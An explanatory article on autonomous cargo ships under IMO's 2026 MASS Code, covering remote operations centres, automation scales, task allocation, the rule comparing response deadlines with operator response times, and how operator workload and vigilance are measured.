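# Operator workload, control transfer and training in autonomous ships

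## Autonomous ships, remote operations centres and the people in them

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. This definition comes from the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. Ships with no crew at all are still rare. Most arrangements depend on people, some on board and some in a remote operations centre (ROC), a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions. A qualified person who does this work is a remote operator. The operator sits at a control station, which is any position, on board or ashore, from which someone can control or monitor functions of the ship, including an ordinary ship's bridge.

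Under the Code, a ship is a MASS if autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces work that the crew on board would otherwise do. Automation alone does not make a ship a MASS; autopilots have held merchant ships on course since the 1920s. "Autonomous" here means that the equipment determines control actions without human intervention, under specified conditions for which its makers have designed and verified it. The test applies to each function separately, so a ship navigated from shore while engineers stand ordinary watches below is a MASS, and the Code's provisions apply to its navigation.

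### One voyage under supervision from shore

A hypothetical small container ship is making an overnight passage between two ports with a master and a few crew on board. In open water, a remote operator ashore keeps the navigational watch. These arrangements follow IMO's Code, which allows people on board and ashore to share watchkeeping provided that the lines of authority between them are clear.

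Before departure, the autonomous navigation system drafts a voyage plan from charts and other hydrographic data. The master checks and approves the plan, and the system should be unable to use or change it without that approval. The crew then cast off, and the officers on the bridge steer the ship out of harbour. Once clear of the port, the ship changes its mode of operation, meaning whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated at a given time, with or without people on board. The concept of operations, a document that describes the ship and how its owner plans to run it, gives the criteria and procedure for the change.

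In open water, the navigation system does most of what an officer of the watch would do. It uses data from radar, cameras and other sensors to predict where surrounding vessels will be. When there is a risk of collision, it calculates and executes a change of course or speed that complies with the international collision regulations. It follows the planned route within preset limits and alerts the master if weather or traffic makes a larger deviation necessary.

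The remote operator's displays show the ship and the traffic around it, the condition of its machinery, the state of the communication link, which systems the operator can control and where control currently lies. The operator can talk to other ships and to the port through the ship's own radio. For most of the night there is little to do except watch and check. When something goes wrong, the alert system should, where practicable, raise no more than one alert for each situation, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences. The operator can override the navigation system using a control that is simple, immediate and independent of that system.

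All this requires situational awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. An operator ashore gets nearly all of it from screens, whereas an officer on the bridge gets part of it by looking out of the window and feeling the ship move.

The people on board this ship still do the physical work of handling mooring lines, looking after the cargo, repairing machinery and fighting fires. The division of work differs from ship to ship, and the owner sets it out in the task allocation summary, an approved document that lists which tasks fall to people and which to machines. Much of even the physical work can be done remotely or automatically. The Code provides for autonomous or remote mooring and anchoring, fire-extinguishing systems that someone can activate from a control station, and rescue equipment that works with no crew present.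 Dividing the work between ship and shore also creates hazards. Someone ashore could start a machine while an engineer on board has a hand inside it, so the Code includes measures to block remote and autonomous activation during servicing.

A data link connects the ship to the operator, usually by satellite or, near the coast, by mobile network. It carries sensor data and images to the operator and commands to the ship. The link should keep its capacity after any single failure, and when capacity does fall, data are sent in a fixed order of priority. If the link fails or becomes too poor, the ship may have to enter a fallback state, a predefined state for when it cannot stay within its operational envelope.

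The operational envelope describes the capabilities and limits within which the whole ship may operate, whereas the operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a single system works as intended. If fog comes down, the cameras are outside their design domain, but the ship remains inside its envelope if the radar still gives an adequate picture. The Code calls this a degraded state. If the radar then fails as well, the ship may well be outside its envelope, and it enters a fallback state, perhaps by anchoring. After hours in which nothing happened, the operator has to work out quickly what is around the ship, in fog and without radar.

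### What automation leaves to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation", an article mainly about industrial process control. She argued that designers see the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator with the tasks they cannot automate. The operator must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But people cannot keep effective watch for long over a process in which hardly anything happens. Skills fade without use, and an operator who has not been controlling the process has no current picture of its state. Automation therefore removes the routine work that kept operators practised and informed, while the rare, difficult situations that remain require more skill than before. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person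 to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

On a ship this becomes a question of workload, the demand that tasks place on an operator's limited attention and time. The operator in the fog goes from too little workload (underload) to too much (overload) within minutes. IMO's Code defines situational awareness but not workload, so a government that wants to set a limit must choose its own measure. The Code does address the problem in general terms. Watchkeeping duties should maintain "operational attentiveness", and people responsible for a MASS should always be able and prepared to take over its autonomous functions without risk to the outcome, with "ample time" and enough information to do so. The Code does not specify how many minutes are "ample", and Bainbridge doubted that a person with nothing to do could stay constantly ready.

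How far Bainbridge's argument holds for ships depends a good deal on where they sail. Ships are slow. If two ships approach each other at a combined 30 knots and are 12 nautical miles apart when one detects the other, they have 24 minutes before they meet. A pilot or a plant operator often has far less time. In the open ocean, an inattentive operator may therefore have time to work out the situation from scratch. Near a coast or in dense traffic, the operator has less time, and the navigation system is more likely to meet something it cannot handle.

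### From MUNIN to the ships of 2026

MUNIN (Maritime Unmanned Navigation through Intelligence in Networks), a research project that the European Union co-funded from 2012 to 2015, developed in detail the idea of supervising merchant ships from a control room. Its partners studied a dry bulk carrier that would cross the ocean with nobody on board. One crew would take the ship out of port and then leave it, and another would board before arrival. In between, automatic systems would navigate the ship and run its engine while operators in a "shore control centre" monitored it and stepped in when necessary. MUNIN tested the concept in simulation and did not build a ship. IMO now calls a shore control centre a ROC.

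*MASS Momentum* (Kei, 2026) describes a shift from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards a spectrum of supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operation. In *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, Georgios Kasimatis expects decision-support tools, ROCs and limited remote-control functions to become widespread before fully autonomous international shipping becomes commonplace. Both write for classification societies, the companies that check ships against technical standards (ABS for Kei, DNV for Kasimatis). These companies have a commercial interest in ships that need approving, which if anything makes their caution about unmanned ships more credible.

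The best-known autonomous ship in service is *Yara Birkeland*, a fully electric container ship that has operated along the Norwegian coast under human supervision since 2022, as Kasimatis notes. In Japan, the second stage of the MEGURI 2040 project has run trials with four vessels and two ROCs, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). IMO (2026) says in a statement on the new Code that the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships is limited but successful trials are increasing. As of late 2026, ships run with help from shore are mostly individual vessels and trial projects. Evidence about their operators comes from small numbers of ships and, to a large extent, from simulators.

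### The standing of the MASS Code

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code as resolution MSC.595(111) at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. The Code is non-mandatory, so its provisions use "should" rather than "shall". A flag state, the country under whose flag a ship sails, can choose whether to use it. IMO points out that, either way, the ship must comply with the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) and the other mandatory instruments that apply to it.

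IMO's Code applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, together with their ROCs, where the flag state considers compliance with other instruments impracticable or insufficient. Chapter I generally covers ships on international voyages, and its threshold for cargo ships is 500 gross tonnage. The Code excludes passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships in non-commercial service. National rules still govern an autonomous ferry that crosses a fjord, or a cargo ship in purely domestic trade, such as *Yara Birkeland*. However, the Committee invited governments to apply the Code to smaller MASS as far as practicable.

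Approval of a ship within this scope also covers the ROC. The ship should carry a MASS Safety Certificate with a record that includes its task allocation summary, and the ROC should hold a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Kasimatis regards this as one of the Code's main changes, because maritime regulation has mostly concerned the vessel, while the Code treats the ship, the ROC, the link between them and the people at both ends as one system for approval. Kasimatis explains that the Code is voluntary because the possible applications differ so much and because safety rules of this kind need practical experience before they become binding. Flag states and classification societies will continue to assess projects case by case.

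That experience is to come from an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies use the voluntary Code and report the results as evidence for a binding one. The Committee agreed in May to establish the phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss a framework, and the Committee invited proposals for its next session, MSC 112. According to IMO's convening letter, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), the session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, so as of early December it has decided nothing about the phase. Under its draft instructions, the MSC 112 working group would develop the framework, a reporting template and the specifications for a shared data repository, and draw up requests to the IMO bodies that will review the Code.

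IMO's report of the May session summarises competing designs from governments and industry. South Korea proposed three stages, modelled on the experience-building phase for the ballast water convention. Japan wanted a standard feedback form and three categories of feedback. One Sea, an industry association for autonomous shipping, asked for strict timelines so that the binding code would not be late. However, the Committee noted a view that the 2030 target should not take precedence over the quality of the rules.

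Under IMO's current road map, the mandatory code will be in development in 2028, along with a new chapter of SOLAS to give it force. Adoption would follow by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. In May, several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption. *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (Cain and Orford, 2022) reported an earlier plan, under which IMO would have adopted the voluntary code in the second half of 2024 and the mandatory code would have entered into force on 1 January 2028. The planned date of entry into force has slipped by four years since that paper, which supports the delegations' doubts.

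The delay matters for operators because some of the hardest questions about them now depend on the experience-building phase. Saudi Arabia had proposed that the Code itself cover human-automation interaction, but IMO's report shows that the Committee agreed it would be more appropriate to consider this during that phase. The Cook Islands objected more broadly that the draft gave too little weight to the human element. It also asked how IMO would secure a fair transition to other work for the many seafarers who may lose their jobs, particularly those from developing countries.

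## Choosing the degree of automation and dividing the tasks

Until the experience-building phase produces rules on human-automation interaction, owners and flag states must decide for each ship how much to automate and which tasks to leave to people. Engineers have ranked degrees of automation on numbered scales since the 1970s, and discussions of autonomous ships often begin with one. Watchkeepers mainly need to know what work each level leaves to the operator.

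### What the scales leave the operator to do

Most later scales of automation imitate the ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does the whole job and the computer only carries out instructions. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it recommends one, and at level 4 it selects one. At all three, the person remains free to do something else. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves. At level 6 it gives notice of what it is about to do, in time for the person to stop it. From level 7 upwards it acts on its own, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports to the person.

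The change from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of inattention. If the navigation system proposes a turn to starboard while the operator is on the telephone, the ship keeps its course at level 5 because nobody has approved the turn, but turns at level 6 because nobody has objected. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, count the human as in control up to level 6, but control at that level depends on the operator's attention.

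A level on this scale does not show which part of a task the computer has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. Each stage can have its own degree of automation. On many bridges, the radar already collects information and works out the tracks of nearby ships, and the autopilot holds the course, but the officer decides when to turn. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also point out that automation changes people's work rather than simply removing it, and can give the operator new things to coordinate. The MASS Code uses the same division. IMO defines a "control action" as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or implementing an action, and an "agent" as the person or software that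 performs or supervises control actions.

Which stage of a task the computer takes over affects how well people cope when it fails. Mica Endsley and David Kaber tested this with a simulated control task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Under normal conditions, people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but after a failure, those who had not been acting themselves recovered less well. The study took place in a laboratory, not on a ship, but the result fits Bainbridge's argument.

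Classification societies have also produced their own scales. Lloyd's Register published one in 2017 with seven levels, from AL0 (manual) to AL6 (fully autonomous and unsupervised). It roughly matches the older scale when both are sorted by the operator's job.

| What the operator does | Sheridan and Verplank | Lloyd's Register |
|---|---|---|
| Decides what to do, with or without advice from the computer | 1–4 | AL0–AL2 |
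| Takes an active part in each decision, for example by approving it | 5 | AL3 |
| Watches, and can stop or override an action | 6 | AL4 |
| Checks occasionally, or learns afterwards what the computer did | 7–9 | AL5 |
| Has no regular part in the work | 10 | AL6 |

IMO's four degrees do not fit into this table because they mix how much the machine does with where the people are. IMO drew them up to sort regulations in its regulatory scoping exercise, a review begun in 2018 of how existing conventions would apply to autonomous ships. A degree-one ship has automated processes and decision support, with seafarers on board ready to take control. Degree-two and degree-three ships are controlled remotely, the former with seafarers on board and the latter without. At degree four, the ship's operating system makes the decisions itself. Operating a degree-three ship can involve jobs as different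 as steering by hand, approving each manoeuvre and watching a screen all night. IMO noted that a ship could operate at more than one degree during a single voyage.

### Why one number does not describe a ship

Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* acknowledges the complaint that the ten levels gave designers no guidance, and adds that the original report was never meant to give any. Such a scale suits ships especially poorly because different people work with a ship's many systems. On a ship "at level AL4", software might run the engines unattended, the navigation system might steer in open water under supervision from shore, and the officers might berth the ship by hand. The label would be roughly right for the remote operator's work but wrong for the engineer's and the officers'. In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Frizell and Weir (2024)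 similarly conclude from highly automated warships that classifying a whole vessel by level is not useful unless it is entirely autonomous.

Rødseth and Wennersberg deny that autonomy comes in degrees. In their example, an ordinary autopilot is autonomous when the sea ahead is empty, because the officer knows that nothing can go wrong for some time. Among obstacles it is only automatic, because the officer must keep judging whether it is still safe to leave it engaged. If the crew connect it to an anti-collision radar that will alert the officer early enough, it is autonomous even among obstacles. The classification depends on whether the officer can safely stop watching the autopilot, which does the same work in each case.

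On this view, the crew's location affects only how quickly someone can respond, not whether a function is autonomous. Rødseth had earlier given location more weight. His 2019 paper *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors* proposed describing a ship by the complexity of the operation, the degree of automation and the presence of operators on board or ashore.

Calling autonomy all-or-nothing is partly a matter of definition, and an owner comparing two designs will still want to know how often each needs a person. But it forces the designer to name the function and the conditions. DNV's 2024 class rules also work by function. According to *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025), the rules have separate notations for navigation, engineering, operations and safety, each with one qualifier for the mode of operation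 and another for the location of control.

The MASS Code has no scale of autonomy. Paragraph II/8.6.2 asks instead for a description of each mode of operation, which should identify:

- which functions are autonomous or remotely operated
- which agents, human or software, perform them
- which agents supervise them, and how
- whether those agents are on board or remote
- which other systems and people take part.

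The MASS Record, which accompanies the ship's safety certificate, sets out the division of tasks in a table for each voyage phase, a part of the voyage with recognisably different surroundings or operations. For every function and mode, the table shows who or what performs the function, who or what supervises it, and where they are. An officer coming on watch could look up "coastal passage, collision avoidance" and see who is responsible for what, which a single level of automation could not show.

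### From a list of functions to an approved division of work

The material for dividing the tasks is spread over several chapters of the Code, so the owner has to arrange it in a usable order. It makes sense to start with a list of functions. IMO splits navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution and monitoring, and each of these can have its own mode.

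The tasks do not have to be divided afresh for every voyage. *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) splits a trip between the Norwegian ports of Orkanger and Trondheim into ten legs and port operations, and the return trip into another ten. It then groups these twenty into six kinds of situation. Only eight different divisions of tasks were needed for three sample functions (energy production, cargo handling and navigation). If the owner moves the ship to another route and can show that every situation there falls within one of the six kinds, the approved division should remain valid.

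Next, the owner sets limits for each function, such as wind, sea state, visibility, daylight and the area in which the data link works. Traffic can also be a limit, and the Code gives the example of a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles.

Each function must then be assigned to a person or a machine. A well-known rule of thumb is the Fitts list, which the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951. It gives people the tasks that call for judgement, improvisation and pattern recognition, and gives machines the fast, precise and repetitive ones. Frizell and Weir find it still remarkably relevant. Some of it is dated, since it rates people as better at storing information long term and software now recognises many patterns well. It also does not cover the problems this division can create in the operator's job. Rødseth and Wennersberg argue that once an operator is available, it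 is usually cheaper to leave some of the complex situations to that person than to build automation that can handle everything. This is probably true, but it leaves the operator with the tasks that were too hard to automate, a problem Bainbridge warned about.

Two checks, which Rødseth and colleagues express mathematically, can catch mistakes in the allocation. Every condition inside the operational envelope must have an allocation for every function, and no condition may have two allocations for the same function. A gap leaves a function unattended, and an overlap means that two agents may each assume that they are responsible for it, or that the other is. Under the Code, remote operators should also not receive any task that they cannot carry out safely and effectively from the ROC.

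When designers name a supervisor for each automated function, they often find that they have created a job unintentionally. Frizell and Weir describe a team in which each operator runs one subsystem. The designers automate two of the posts and ask one remaining person to monitor both machines. This reduces the team by one but turns the remaining operator into a monitor, a role that people perform badly over long periods. In a more complicated organisation, the designers may not notice this change.

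The owner then has to estimate each person's workload in each phase. A simple estimate lists what the person must do in an hour, how long each task takes and which tasks can overlap. The average workload can be misleading. A remote operator who makes a two-minute check every 15 minutes is busy for eight minutes an hour, but an alert about a crossing ship, a call from the port and a machinery alarm could all arrive within the same minute.

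The next step is the risk assessment, for which the Code refers to RBAT, among other methods. The European Maritime Safety Agency commissioned this risk-based assessment tool for autonomous ships. It has 19 steps, according to Neurohr and colleagues. The analysts describe the ship's missions and control functions, work out how each function could fail, and rate the risk from the severity of the worst outcome, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the ship's exposure to the conditions that make the failure dangerous. If a safeguard relies on an operator stepping in, the analysts also consider the operator's response time and workload, and whether the supervision is active or passive. An operator who is already overloaded therefore cannot count as a strong safeguard. If the risk is too high, the owner changes the limits, the allocation or the number of people, and repeats the estimates.

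The result goes into the task allocation summary. Under paragraph 2.4 of annex 1 of the Code, the summary covers normal, abnormal and emergency situations and focuses on the control actions each agent will perform. It should also allow evaluation of the operators' expected workload and their "cognitive support", meaning the help the system gives them in understanding and deciding. The applicant submits the summary for preliminary design approval, again for final approval, and once more if the concept changes during operation.

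To evaluate workload, a flag state needs a summary that shows not only who does each task but also how often the task occurs, how long it takes and what else the same person may be doing. The flag state should take this summary into account when it decides how many people the ship and the ROC need, so omitting the busiest ten minutes of a voyage may lead it to set the manning level too low. The Code sets no limit for workload, so two flag states could read the same accurate summary and disagree about whether the workload is acceptable.

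### How long an operator may turn away

An allocation names the supervisor of a function but does not show whether that person must watch it continuously. Rødseth and colleagues propose to settle this by comparing two times. The response deadline (TDL) is the shortest time for which the automation can keep a function safe by itself in a given situation. The maximum response time (TMR) is the longest time that the operator would need, in the same situation, to reach the control position, understand what is happening and be ready to act. The operator may turn away only while

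TDL > TMR.

If the navigation system can keep the ship safe for at least 15 minutes, an operator who needs no more than two minutes to respond can do something else, but 15 minutes is not enough if the only person available is asleep and needs 20. Rødseth and colleagues suggest rough response times of one minute for people who are awake but busy with another task and 20 minutes for a sleeping crew. Rødseth and Wennersberg think that an operator in a control room would very likely need less than a minute, but they rely partly on experiments with car drivers. For *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues instead asked experts on ocean-going merchant ships.

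A rule based on time suits ships better than cars. Rødseth (2022), in *Who will be first*, compares a car that travels at 100 km/h and detects obstacles at 50 metres with a ship that travels at 30 km/h and detects them at 6,000 metres. The driver would have two seconds to react and the crew 12 minutes. These figures are the detection range divided by the speed, so they are the longest possible deadlines for a stationary obstacle. If the obstacle is another ship approaching at the same speed, the crew has at most six minutes, and the ship needs part of that time to turn.

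The automation must also be able to predict when it will need the operator. Many systems can run safely for a while but cannot predict for how long. According to Rødseth and Wennersberg, the operator of such a system remains in control and must pay continuous attention, leaving the position only for short periods and on their own judgement. They reserve the term "constrained autonomy" for conditions in which the system can reliably alert the operator in time. These conditions are narrower than the system's operational design domain. For example, a system that works perfectly in heavy traffic but could fail there with ten seconds' notice still needs continuous attention, even though it is within its design domain.

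Rødseth and colleagues sketch how a controller could apply the rule. The controller waits until the operator gives it control and then navigates. If the traffic becomes too dense, it signals the operator to intervene and keeps steering in the meantime. If the operator does not respond by the deadline, it puts the ship into a fallback state. The ship's overall deadline is the shortest deadline among its functions, so a long deadline for navigation helps little if the engine needs attention in two minutes.

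The response time can exceed the deadline for several reasons. The deadline can shorten suddenly if another ship turns towards this one. Rødseth and colleagues concede that a control system can model the weather and the coastline but cannot predict what the person steering another ship will do. The response time can lengthen if the communication link is slow or the operator is already dealing with something else. A single fault may also have both effects. For example, a power failure may shorten the deadline by stopping the engine and lengthen the response time by filling the operator's screen with alerts.

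The rule works for a handover, in which the automation detects a situation and passes it to the operator, but silent errors are harder to guard against. If the system misreads its sensors without detecting the error, it gives no alert, and the operator must notice the problem unprompted and take over. An operator who has correctly turned away because the calculated deadline was long is badly placed to do so. The University of York's *Boundaries of autonomy* describes a project that studied whether operators ashore can use their wider view to detect and diagnose hazardous deviations in time to act. Trials with maritime practitioners raised concerns that developers need to address before they introduce such ships. The inequality is therefore necessary for safety but not sufficient, as its proponents say, and it is only as reliable as the system's estimate of its own limits.

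### An example for a small container ship

As an illustration, the table below applies the method to a ship like the one in the overnight voyage described earlier. The times are invented, and a full summary would contain many more functions.

| Phase | Function | Agent | Supervisor | Response deadline | Operator's duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port | Steering and collision avoidance | Officer on the bridge | Master on the bridge | 0 (a person already has control) | Officer steers without a break |
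| Port | Engine and power | Software | Engineer in the engine control room | 30 seconds | Stay at the controls |
| Port | Fire detection and containment | Software | Engineer on board | 5 minutes | Respond within 1 minute |
| Coastal water | Steering and collision avoidance | Software | Officer on the bridge | Some minutes, but the system cannot calculate it | Watch continuously and take over if necessary |
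| Coastal water | Engine and power | Software | Engineer, awake on board | 5 minutes | Other work allowed; respond within 1 minute |
| Coastal water | Fire detection and containment | Software | Engineer, awake on board | 5 minutes | Other work allowed; respond within 1 minute |
| Open water, night | Steering and collision avoidance | Software | Remote operator | 15 minutes | Other work in the ROC allowed; respond within 2 minutes |
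| Open water, night | Engine and power | Software | Engineer, asleep on board | 60 minutes | Sleep allowed; respond within 20 minutes |
| Open water, night | Fire detection and containment | Software | Remote operator | 5 minutes | Respond within 2 minutes and wake the crew |

In open water the shortest deadline is five minutes, for fire. The engineer, who handles fires in the other phases, is asleep and needs 20 minutes to respond, which is too long. The remote operator can make the first response instead, provided that an extinguishing system that is safe for anyone in the compartment, such as water mist, can be started from shore. The engineer can still sleep, because the deadline for the engine is an hour. It is therefore more informative to compare each function's deadline with the response time of the person responsible for it than to compare one deadline with one response time for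 the whole ship.

Checking the table one row at a time also misses problems that arise when two tasks coincide. Suppose a fire breaks out in the engine room while another ship is approaching. If the fire occupies the remote operator for ten minutes, the response time for collision avoidance rises from two minutes to 12. This is still within the 15-minute deadline, but the fire may have stopped the engine, and the deadline is shorter for a ship without propulsion because it has fewer ways to avoid a collision. Calling the master does not help, because a sleeping master also needs 20 minutes to respond. The owner would probably have to pay to keep a second remote operator on call.

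### An empty bridge in the open ocean

Polaris Shipping, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, the navigation company Avikus and the classification society ABS are studying an arrangement much like the one in the open-water rows, but with the supervisors on board. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports that they signed an agreement for a concept study, announced in June. The ship is one of Polaris's 325,000-deadweight-tonne ore carriers, which spend much of their time in the open ocean. The crew would stay on board, but the bridge would be empty during deep-sea passages when certain low-risk conditions hold. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reports that the technology might reduce working hours and improve safety.

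Engine rooms have worked in a similar way for decades. On many merchant ships, nobody is in the engine room at night, and an alarm in the duty engineer's cabin sounds if something needs attention. *Learning to Swim* reports that an earlier project, B ZERO, aimed to do the same for the bridge, leaving it without a watch for eight hours on a ship that still had a crew.

The division of work in the new study closely matches the inequality. Polaris will use records of real operations to derive figures that include human response times, including the maximum. Avikus will define how the navigation system should operate and what it must be able to do, which has to include a reliable deadline. HD Hyundai Heavy Industries will identify changes to the ship's design, and ABS will review safety and look for gaps in the regulations. One likely gap concerns the rule in the collision regulations that every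 ship must keep a proper look-out by sight and hearing at all times.

If the officers are asleep and need 20 minutes to take control, and two ships are closing at a combined 30 knots, the system must detect the other ship at least 10 nautical miles away, plus whatever distance the manoeuvre takes. Rødseth and Wennersberg think that a 20-minute deadline may be feasible in the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar. The radar will usually detect a large ship at that distance. It may not detect a small fibreglass yacht until it is, say, four nautical miles away, which leaves 12 minutes at a combined 20 knots. So either an officer must be awake and near the bridge, or the navigation system must be able to avoid small craft without help. A very large ore carrier also turns and stops slowly, which leaves the officers less time to take over.

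The partners will release their findings as a technical publication. Avikus expects the unmanned bridge to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the MASS Code, but it is selling a product in that market. A concept study also cannot yet show how an unmanned bridge works at sea.

### Can anyone always be ready to take over?

Under paragraph II/8.7.2 of the Code, people should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions, which has to be reconciled with an empty bridge. The stated reason is that operating a MASS without any human interaction "has limitations". In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, based on a late draft of the Code, Friedman (2026) argues that the demand for human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship. She finds that the problem is acknowledged in the paragraph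 but not elaborated on, and doubts whether a completely autonomous function can exist in practice under the Code.

The contradiction can logically be avoided, because the Code's definition of "autonomous" excludes human intervention only under specified conditions, and a person can be available to intervene without doing so. The practical question is what "always prepared" requires of that person.

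If the Code means that operators must be ready at every instant, the maximum response time must be zero. Nobody could then turn away from an autonomous function, the bridge could never be empty, and automation would save very little work. If it means that they must be ready before the response deadline expires, constrained autonomy is acceptable. Other parts of the Code support the second reading. Paragraph II/8.7.4 gives operators "ample time" to establish situational awareness, which they would not need if they were always at the controls with a current picture. Paragraph II/10.7 calls for software that lets them take over in a time frame that minimises risk and disruption. Fjørtoft and Rødseth (2020), in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, likewise treat enough time to gain situational awareness as something the interface designer must provide.

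Frizell and Weir's objection applies even to this milder reading. They argue that automation tends to fail at short notice and in the most complex situations, when a person who was not following events is least able to help and may also be out of practice. Adding another automatic system to deal with the first failure does not solve the problem, because if that system fails too, the person takes over later and in a worse situation. Frizell and Weir would therefore either keep a person in control with the machine assisting, or give the machine a complete task and assume no human intervention even when it fails. Paragraph II/8.7.2 rules out the second option because it calls for someone prepared to take over every autonomous function. The Code thus steers shipowners towards automation with a person on standby, which Frizell and Weir advise against.

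How serious this is depends on how much notice the operator gets. Frizell and Weir have warships in mind, where battle damage comes without warning. They accept that a formal handover is practicable in a car when the system recognises in advance that it is approaching the limit of its remit. A merchant ship in the open ocean is closer to that case, since there are often many minutes for a handover, although an error that raises no alarm could still remove that time. Their argument is much stronger near the coast, where the system cannot calculate the deadline for a handover. The officer therefore has to watch continuously, which people do badly, and may have to act quickly.

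The row for steering in coastal water is therefore the weakest in the example. The officer has to be on the bridge anyway, so letting the software steer saves the owner no labour. It would be better for the officer to steer, with the software giving advice and warnings. The officer would then stay in practice and already know where the other ships are when something goes wrong.

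## Operator workload: too little, too much and how it is measured

A remote operator can fail because there is too much to do or because there has been almost nothing to do for hours. Relieving one problem can worsen the other. For example, automating more tasks to help a busy operator leaves even less to do during quiet hours.

### What happens at each end

When people cannot give all their tasks enough attention, they concentrate on whatever seems most urgent and stop checking the rest, which psychologists call attentional tunnelling. An operator working out how to avoid a fishing boat may handle it well but not notice that the engine is overheating. Overloaded people also forget what they meant to come back to and often stop thinking ahead.

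Operators with too little to do get bored, and their attention drifts. They may still look at the radar every few minutes without taking in what it shows. When an alert sounds, they respond late because they have no current picture of the situation.

Textbooks often draw the relation between workload and performance as an upside-down U, with performance best at moderate workload. The curve is a fair summary but little help to a designer, because the best level of workload differs between people and between hours of the night. Based on driving-simulator experiments, the psychologists Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed in 2002 that a person's attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little. If they are right, a bored operator can be overloaded by a situation that a busier one could manage. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard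 Monitoring* (2026), a study of people who supervise ground and aerial vehicles, also describes a sudden shift from disengagement to high demand.

### The vigilance decrement

People become worse at detecting rare signals as a watch goes on, a decline called the vigilance decrement. The classic evidence comes from the British psychologist Norman Mackworth. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could usefully search for submarines. In experiments Mackworth published in 1948, participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, one each second, and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the fourth, so most of the decline came within the first hour.

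Psychologists still disagree about why people's attention declines during long periods of monitoring. One explanation is that a dull task does not stimulate people enough to hold their attention. Another is that sustained watching is hard work that uses up mental resources. People who have just done such a task often rate it as demanding and stressful, which supports the second explanation. The cause matters in a control room because it affects whether an operator needs something to do or a break.

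The operator may also have become more cautious rather than less perceptive. Signal detection theory sorts responses into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, and *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) applies it to operators' trust in automation. If hits and false alarms both fall during a watch, the operator may see as much as before but want stronger evidence before reporting a target. In that case, more practice at spotting targets would not help much.

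Mackworth's figures do not transfer directly to ships. The double step in his test was over in a second, whereas an approaching ship stays on the radar for many minutes and the system will usually raise an alert. But his participants were given a dozen signals every half hour, and a remote operator may go for days without one. The decline in vigilance probably matters most for errors that raise no alert.

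### Measuring workload and awareness

The most common measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. The operator rates a task from 0 to 100 on six scales. In the full version, the operator also compares the scales in 15 pairs and chooses the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator chose it. The table gives invented ratings from a remote operator after a quiet night watch.

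| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Performance (0 = perfect, 100 = failure) | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Effort | 55 | 4 | 220 |
| Frustration | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Total | 180 | 15 | 620 |

The weighted score is 620 / 15, or about 41. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, here 180 / 6 = 30. Neither number shows that this operator was bored, because an officer in moderate traffic could also score 41, with high mental demand and little frustration. The separate scales are more informative. Low demand combined with high effort and frustration suggests someone struggling to stay attentive. Operators also fill in the questionnaire after the event, so a single rating for a whole watch blends ten frantic minutes with hours of calm.

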